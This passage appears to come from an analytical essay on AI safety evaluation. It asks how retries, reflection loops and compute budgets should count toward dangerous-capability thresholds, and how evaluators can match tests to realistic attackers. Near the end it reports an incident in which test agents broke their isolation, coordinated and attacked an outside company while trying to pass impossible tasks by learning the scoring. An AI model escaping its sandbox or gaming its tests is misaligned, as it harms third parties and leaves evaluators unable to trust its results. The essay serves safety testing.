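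METR's guidelines on "spurious" failures, described in the first section, support giving a model some help with self-correction, such as a general instruction to review failed work. They offer less support for a note that depends on the official scorer's verdict, because that verdict adds information the model did not have.

### What the rules require

Developers' safety policies define the capabilities that call for stronger safeguards. OpenAI reproduces the definition of Critical cyber capability from its Preparedness Framework in the Astra card. A model qualifies if it meets either of two conditions:

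- It can find previously unknown flaws of all severity levels in many well-protected critical systems, and develop working attacks on them, without human intervention.
- It can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets from start to finish, given only a high-level goal.

Both conditions limit human help, but neither caps the number of attempts, requires success on the first, or mentions notes from earlier failures. An attack that works after many hours of mistakes could satisfy the definition, as long as the model overcame them on its own. Evaluators would have to interpret whether a person who reports a failed attempt is intervening.

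OpenAI also describes its test results as "a lower bound on potential capabilities" and lists longer runs, additional prompting and different scaffolds among the things that could reveal more. A reflection loop falls within that list, but the statement includes no figure for how much reflection might add.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy has treated elicitation as something that accumulates after a model's release. The *Claude 4.1 System Card* says the version then in force required a new assessment when a model was notably more capable on automated tests, which the policy linked to a fourfold or greater increase in effective compute. The policy also required one when six months' worth of further training and other elicitation methods had accumulated. Claude Opus 4.1 met neither condition compared with Claude Opus 4, so the policy did not require new tests, though Anthropic ran some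 voluntarily.

That rule accounted for people finding better ways to use a model whose weights have not changed, which could include a new method of reflection. But the trigger was the passage of time, so a loop that greatly improved results in its first month would not have met the second condition by itself. Anthropic replaced that version of the policy with version 3 in February 2026.

In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic bases its decisions about dangerous capabilities on more than a test score. It treats the model as able to help with known chemical and biological weapons, a level it calls CB-1, but not with new ones, which would be CB-2. Anthropic reports that Opus 5.5 did not improve on several weaknesses the company had considered disqualifying in Claude Mythos 5.1. These weaknesses limit how far the model can replace scarce human experts.

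For a judgment of that kind, the important question about reflection is whether the weaknesses persist when the model can review its failures. A reliable ability to find and correct its own bad experimental plans would matter more than a few extra points on a question set. The same question applies to Anthropic's later models. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), dated 9 November, announces one underlying model in two versions, and only Fable has the strong safeguards that allow its release to all users. An estimate of the underlying model's abilities therefore bears on both versions, while the safeguards affect how much of that ability each user can use.

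The European Code of Practice comes closest to a test that evaluators could apply to reflection. Its signatories agree to match the elicitation abilities of people who might misuse the model. Many of these people could use a loop that stores notes and restarts an agent, because one takes little skill to build. The evaluator still has to decide what feedback these people would receive and how often they could try again.

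## Whether the gains should count for a deployed model

The people who might misuse a model differ in how they find out that an attempt has failed, how often they can start again and how much they can spend, so a gain available to one may be unavailable to another. Some researchers argue that evaluators should count gains from repeated attempts because attackers will seek them out. Others have raised objections that would lead an evaluator to discount these gains, though several of the objections come from work on quite different questions.

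### The case for counting

Wei and colleagues hold that an assessment of a hacking agent has to include the improvements an attacker could make cheaply. They point out that these improvements take no expert knowledge, so they could help unskilled attackers too. A score from one attempt describes only an attacker who gives up after the first failure. Real attackers may also have means that the study left out, such as browsing the web, or reading a failed run and rewriting the instructions by hand.

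The purpose of a safety test is also a reason to count the gains. *AI companies should be safety-testing the most capable versions of their models*, a LessWrong post, states the argument in its title. One participant in the discussion added that the most capable version doesn't exist yet at release, because people keep building better scaffolds. An evaluator who leaves out even a simple retry loop therefore measures less capability than users will soon have. In a 2026 conference talk, *Implications of Large-Scale Test-Time Compute*, Brown proposes updating developers' preparedness frameworks "to account for realistic high-compute use".

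AISI notes that as tokens get cheaper, capabilities that were once too expensive for most people become affordable. A developer that publishes a model's weights therefore has to consider what an attacker will be able to afford in a few years.

These arguments show that evaluators should count more than the first attempt, but they set no upper limit. A METR note on measuring ability (2026) quotes an example from Kapoor and colleagues. AlphaCode, an early programming system, solved almost none of its problems on the first try, over 15 per cent with a thousand retries and over 30 per cent with a million. Someone who counts everything a model "can be made to do" would have to credit AlphaCode with over 30 per cent, although few users would pay for a million tries.

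The arguments also have little to do with reflection in particular. In Wei and colleagues' counts, ten plain attempts solved nearly as many tasks as ten refined ones, so their attacker would be paying mostly for repeated attempts. That may not matter for an estimate of hazard, because a break-in harms the victim just as much when the agent succeeds by luck.

### The case against counting

Huang and colleagues began their study of self-correction by asking why a model that can correct its own answer doesn't give the right answer in the first place. They suggest that a good prompt should already get a well-trained model's best answer, and that asking for a review only adds text that may lead the model away from it. If so, any gain in a test with an answer key would come from the key. They were writing about reasoning problems, but the objection applies to any dangerous-capability evaluation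 in which the scoring program determines when the model stops.

An agent that launches an attack and sees it fail gets information about the target that wasn't in the prompt, and it can use that information whether or not it also receives a score. The puzzle assumes that the model has no more information on its second attempt than on its first, so this answers it for software and hacking, where the agent can run its attempts, but not for a written laboratory procedure that nobody has tried.

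The gain may also be due to the scaffold rather than the model. For a similar reason, Wei and colleagues do not let their attacker use outside expertise. But a loop that only restarts the model and stores its notes supplies no knowledge of the task, and anyone who uses an agent needs some scaffold. The objection is stronger when the loop adds information missing from the original instructions, as in the Self-Refine experiments.

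Another objection to any-correct scoring is that it rewards correct answers nobody could pick out. For example, GLM-5 often wrote a correct program but failed to submit it. This objection is weaker for tasks where answers can be checked automatically. Public example tests would have identified nearly all of GLM-5's correct programs, and an attacker can often try every candidate on the target. Picking out a correct answer is harder without such a check. *Large Language Monkeys*, a 2024 study of repeated sampling, found that selection by voting or learned scoring models stops improving after several hundred samples, even though the chance that at least one sample is correct keeps rising.

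The objection about spending is harder to answer. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, raised it about laws that regulate models by the computing used to train them, such as the European Union's AI Act, which has a threshold of 10²⁵ operations. Ord estimates that a tenfold increase in computing during use improves performance about as much as a fivefold increase during training. A model trained with 10²⁴ operations might therefore perform like one trained with nearly 10²⁷ if its user used 10,000 times the usual computing on each answer. A regulator could count computing during use toward the threshold, but Ord warns that whether a model crossed it would then depend on what people do with the model as well as on the model itself. The rule would regulate dangerous uses instead of dangerous objects, which he considers harder.

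Capability thresholds have the same problem. With a perfect verifier and enough attempts, any model with some chance of success on every task will eventually pass, so the tester's budget can determine the result.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* found that extra tokens brought diminishing returns and then a plateau in every release period it examined. Models trained with more compute also scored higher at any token budget, which offers some reassurance that a weak model can't match the strongest ones just by using more tokens. But the study also found that the largest useful budget has grown over time, and on AISI's capture-the-flag tasks all ten models were still improving at 50 million tokens, so the plateau can't serve as a fixed limit.

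*Beyond Training* (2026) draws a more practical conclusion from the same facts, arguing that training thresholds can still serve as a first screen but need to be paired with rules about the compute used when a model is run. The equivalent for capability tests is to state the compute budget openly. A rule that allows only one attempt also sets a budget, though a very small one, so the result still depends on how much compute is allowed.

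### Matching the test to the actor

Most of the replies so far depend on who is using the model and for what. That suggests a middle position, in which a gain counts towards the hazard from a particular actor if that actor would have the same success signal, ability to start over and budget as the model had in the test.

McFadyen and colleagues come close to this when they recommend that evaluators justify each choice of protocol by the purpose of the test, the setting where people will use the model, or the actor the test is meant to represent. They take results at high budgets to show what a well-funded group could do, and results at low budgets to show what almost anyone could do. Wei and colleagues likewise want targets that an attacker can reset to be assessed separately from those he can't.

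Each condition can fail on its own. An attacker may have a perfect copy of a program and plenty of money, yet see only a dropped connection when an attack fails. Someone breaking into a live network may know immediately that the attempt has failed but have no second chance. A beginner in a laboratory may get a clear signal, such as a dead cell culture, and be unable to interpret it. The signal must therefore be one that the particular actor can interpret. A test that includes an expert or a scoring program can easily hide this requirement.

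The budget should also cover more than the model's tokens. METR's note on metrics recommends including every cost of an attempt, such as the price of running an experiment. For attempts on a copied program, these extra costs are small. In a laboratory, reagents and weeks of waiting may cost far more than the tokens, so the actor may be unable to afford five attempts that look cheap in a test.

When one of the conditions does not hold, the evaluator can often rerun the test without it. If the actor would not be told whether an answer was correct, the software can save each answer without giving feedback and credit only the last. If the actor could not reset the target, the evaluator can score a single run. The result may still include some gain from self-reflection, since an agent can correct itself during a run.

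Determined attackers complicate the rule because they can change their position, for instance by practising on an imitation of a protected system. The evaluator then has to estimate how good an imitation they could build. Another weakness is that an evaluator who chooses the actor can pick one that produces a convenient answer. Naming the actors before the test would limit this, as would publishing results for more than one.

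The rule counts the whole gain if the conditions match, so evaluators don't have to separate the effect of reflection from that of plain retries. The separation matters when they want to apply a result to a different actor, because notes may help someone who gets only two or three attempts, while plain repetition would help them little.

### One task set and four actors

The invented task set used to compare reflection with plain retries also shows how the verdict can change. Suppose a developer requires stronger safeguards for any model that scores at least 0.50. The model and the tasks, half easy and half hard, are the same as before.

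| Actor | What the actor has | Score | At or above 0.50? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intruder on a live system that shuts him out after one failure | One attempt | 0.26 | No |
| Attacker with a copied program and a plain restart script | Five plain attempts and a reliable signal | 0.53 | Yes |
| The same attacker with a note-writing loop | Five reflective attempts and a reliable signal | 0.66 | Yes |
| User with five written answers and no means of checking them | Five plain attempts, one picked at random | 0.26 | No |

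The user in the last row gains nothing from the four extra answers, because each of the five has the same average chance of being right. A majority vote might help him on the easy tasks if the wrong answers differed. Any-correct scoring would give him the same 0.53 as the attacker, so the developer would add safeguards against something he can't do.

In the table, reflection raises the attacker's score but doesn't change the verdict. It would change the verdict only for an attacker limited to exactly three attempts, such as one facing a login page that locks after the third failure. Three plain attempts reach 0.47, which is below the threshold, and three reflective ones reach 0.54, which is above it. Both methods fall short with two attempts and pass with four. If the limit is money and a reflective attempt costs twice as much as a plain one, four plain attempts cross the threshold and cost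 less than three reflective ones.

A developer that looked only at the overall average would also miss how much reflection raises the score on the hard tasks. Easy tasks contribute 0.48 of the 0.53 scored with five plain attempts. If only the hard tasks represent something seriously harmful, the relevant scores are 0.10 with plain attempts and 0.36 with reflection. Both are below 0.50, but the second is more than three times the first.

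All of this assumes that the threshold is appropriate. If the developer derived 0.50 from the performance of human experts who had one attempt each, only the first row compares the model with them on equal terms. The other rows would have to be compared with experts who could also retry.

### Who has to show the match

Evaluators seldom know an attacker's budget or how closely he could imitate a target, so they have to decide where the burden of proof lies. They can exclude a gain until there is evidence that real actors could get it, or include it until there is evidence that real actors couldn't.

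A developer that wants to leave out a gain should explain which of the three conditions the actor lacks and how it knows this. A missed capability usually does more harm than a false alarm, so including the gain is safer. The developer is also better placed than outsiders to produce the evidence, since it has the model, the usage records and the profits from release. The European Code of Practice's rule on elicitation is already broadly consistent with this approach.

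That presumption needs limits, or AlphaCode's million retries would count as well. The evidence supports different defaults for different kinds of work:

- For programs and files that an attacker can copy, evaluators can assume unlimited fresh starts and usually a clear sign of success. A budget of 50 million tokens per task is a modest assumption at about ten dollars a run.
- For live systems with active defenders, one attempt is a reasonable starting point, unless many identical targets exist or the attacker could practise on a copy.
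- For laboratory work, a few rounds with slow and partly unreliable results are more realistic than instant verdicts. A written answer that nobody has tested earns credit only for the final version.

If the facts are still unknown, the evaluator can publish the score with and without the gain and state the assumption that explains the difference. The developer should then decide how cautious to be based on whether it can reverse its decision. Published weights can't be recalled, so a developer that plans to publish them should act on the higher score. A developer that runs the model on its own servers can start with tight restrictions and relax them once its records show how people retry.

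### Ability and the hazard of the product

A test without safeguards estimates the model's ability, but people who use the model through a developer's service face refusals, monitoring and account closures. Any of these can cut a series of attempts short, so someone who loses their account after the second attempt would not benefit from a gain that appears on the fifth.

Suppose that after each failed attempt the developer has a fixed chance of noticing and shutting the user out for good. On the invented task set, the scores after at most five attempts would be:

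| Chance of a ban after each failure | Plain attempts | Reflective attempts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.53 | 0.66 |
| One in five | 0.44 | 0.52 |
| One in two | 0.35 | 0.39 |

Although the model's ability is the same in every row, a one-in-five chance brings the plain attempts below the threshold and leaves the reflective ones above it. A one-in-two chance brings both well below it and shrinks the advantage of reflection from 13 points to 3, because few users last long enough to benefit from their notes.

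These figures hold only if a ban stops the user for good. The notes are ordinary text, so a banned user can paste them into a second account, or into another company's model, and carry on from where he stopped. Developers who count bans as a safeguard should therefore measure how often banned users come back. They should not count any safeguard that they haven't tested against someone who keeps trying.

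None of these controls apply to someone who steals the weights or downloads an openly published model. Ord points out that such people still have to pay for inference, the computing a model uses when it runs. He argues that if the best results require a great deal of inference, stolen weights become less valuable and open ones less dangerous. The expense would limit someone who wants to attack thousands of targets at once, but it is a weak limit on attacking a single target, because an ordinary hacking task costs so little. Ord also observes that people with more money will be able to buy better answers, so the danger from open weights depends partly on who wants to use them.

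The two estimates inform different decisions. A developer needs the score without safeguards and with generous retries to decide how strongly to guard the weights or whether to publish them. To decide whether to offer the model as a service, it also needs to know how many attempts its controls would allow in practice. An evaluator who reports one number for both decisions will either overstate the risk from the service or understate the risk from published or stolen weights.

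### Agents that persist without a malicious user

So far, a person with bad intentions has been driving the repeated attempts. An agent can also keep trying on its own after a user with a legitimate request has stopped paying attention. Bans and refusals do little in that case, because the request looks harmless and the account holder has done nothing wrong.

In the clearest example so far, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July 2026 while OpenAI was testing their hacking ability. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes about 1,200 agents that should have been working in isolation but found a way to communicate. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them took part in the attack. Because of a mistake, many had tasks that were impossible, and they looked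 for ways to pass anyway. METR believes the attack was mainly an attempt to learn how the scoring worked.

According to METR, the agents reached milestones that none could have reached alone, often because some ran experiments that put their own tasks at risk to get information for the rest. One agent's failure could then inform another's next attempt, much as a reflection note does for a single agent.

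The investigation does not measure a gain from reflection. METR didn't compare the agents with similar ones that had no shared messages, and it doesn't report how success changed from one attempt to the next. The agents also used the messages to pass on tools and divide up the work, so any advantage would have several causes. METR's staff had so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable.

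The incident does matter for how evaluators count attempts. If runs that share a computer system can exchange information, a pass@k score no longer describes independent attempts, and it doesn't describe a planned team of agents either. Evaluators who launch many runs at once need to check that the runs are isolated from each other. They also need to check that each success is genuine, because an agent with a long budget and a task it can't solve has time to look for ways to pass without solving it.

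The matching rule is easier to apply to an agent of this kind than to a criminal, because the developer or customer sets the agent's budget, decides what it remembers and knows which systems it can reach. Evaluators can therefore test it under the conditions it will have. A company that lets its agents run for days and share notes will learn little about what they could do from a test with one short, isolated attempt. Capability scores do not measure propensity, so even a score based on many attempts cannot show whether the agents would go beyond their instructions.

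### Reporting a curve and what it costs

Brown, AISI, and McFadyen and colleagues all propose replacing the single score with a curve that shows performance at each level of compute. Readers could then look up the performance at a budget that fits the actor they are concerned about. McFadyen and colleagues also want evaluators to state the rules on submissions and feedback, and to compare models over the same wide range of budgets. Wei and colleagues ask for at least enough attempts, and enough rounds per attempt, for the score to stop rising, and for evidence that it has.

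AISI's results show how much testing at a single token budget can miss. When AISI raised the token limit from 2.5 million to 50 million, one recent model's 80 per cent time horizon on cyber tasks rose from about 40 minutes to about four hours. The estimate for the most capable models rose from roughly two hours to 14. The trend over the past year was also about 60 per cent steeper at the higher limit, so the budget affects forecasts as well as current scores.

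"Stops rising" needs a definition. McFadyen and colleagues compare the score at the largest budget with the score at half of it, and convert the difference into points per tenfold increase:

remaining growth = (score at full budget − score at half budget) / log₁₀ 2

Wei and colleagues describe growth of less than 1 point as weak. On the invented task set, the score grows by 19 points between five and ten plain attempts, and growth doesn't fall below 1 point until about 500 attempts, when the model has solved practically everything. An evaluator who followed their advice exactly would report a score near 1.00 for a model that solves a hard task once in fifty tries. The advice works better with a ceiling, so that evaluators add attempts until the score levels off or they reach the most the relevant actor could afford. If the score is still rising at that point, it remains a fair estimate for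 that actor and a lower bound for anyone with more money.

METR's note on metrics observes that a plain score at a reasonable budget can replace a curve if performance hardly changes with spending. Otherwise, one useful summary is the "cost of pass", which Erol and colleagues define as the cost of one attempt divided by its chance of success. If a plain attempt costs $1, the expected cost of a success in the invented set is $2 on an easy task and $50 on a hard one. The formula assumes independent retries, so a whole reflective sequence has to count as one attempt, at its average cost. If that average is $2, the expected cost of a success doubles to $4 on an easy task but falls by more than half, to about $22, on a hard one. An evaluator can compare these costs with what an attacker stands to gain.

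METR also warns that curves are tricky to measure. An agent may work differently if it knows it has a day instead of a week, so the first day of a week-long run is not the same as a day-long run. Ideally, the agent should know its budget and the scoring rule. Checking progress partway through a run may also take a lot of effort when no quick verifier exists.

Longer runs and extra conditions would also make testing more expensive and time-consuming. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reports that soaring computing costs are already straining the researchers who test frontier models, and that some of them get far less time with a model before its release than they used to.

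Computing may be the smaller part of what hacking tests require. At AISI's average of $10 a run, five runs of each of its 71 capture-the-flag tasks would cost about $3,550. Testing all four combinations of notes or no notes and verdict or no verdict would cost about $14,000. Newer models may cost more, and network simulations do, but these sums are small compared with the harm a mistaken release could do. One long run also yields the whole curve up to its limit. Finding the time is harder, and laboratory trials can't use the single-run shortcut.

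Evaluators can save money by finding the token budget with the lowest cost per success. AISI and Irregular found that the cost per success falls at first, because very short runs almost never succeed, and later rises, as extra tokens go to runs that have already gone wrong. Testing near that budget gives the most information per dollar, but it may miss hard tasks that a patient attacker would pay more to solve. AISI is also trying to forecast the results of expensive runs from cheaper ones, and to define "minimum informative budgets" by checking whether a larger budget still lets a model solve harder tasks. Reliable forecasts would remove much of the cost, but AISI still lists this as an open question.

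In the meantime, evaluators can test in stages. If the model passes the threshold on its first attempts alone, further attempts can't change the conclusion. The gain also doesn't matter for this decision if the model stays below the threshold even with perfect feedback on whether each attempt is correct, notes, any-correct scoring and the largest budget available to any relevant actor. Evaluators need the more demanding comparisons only when the threshold lies between those two scores, and then only for the conditions on which the actors differ.
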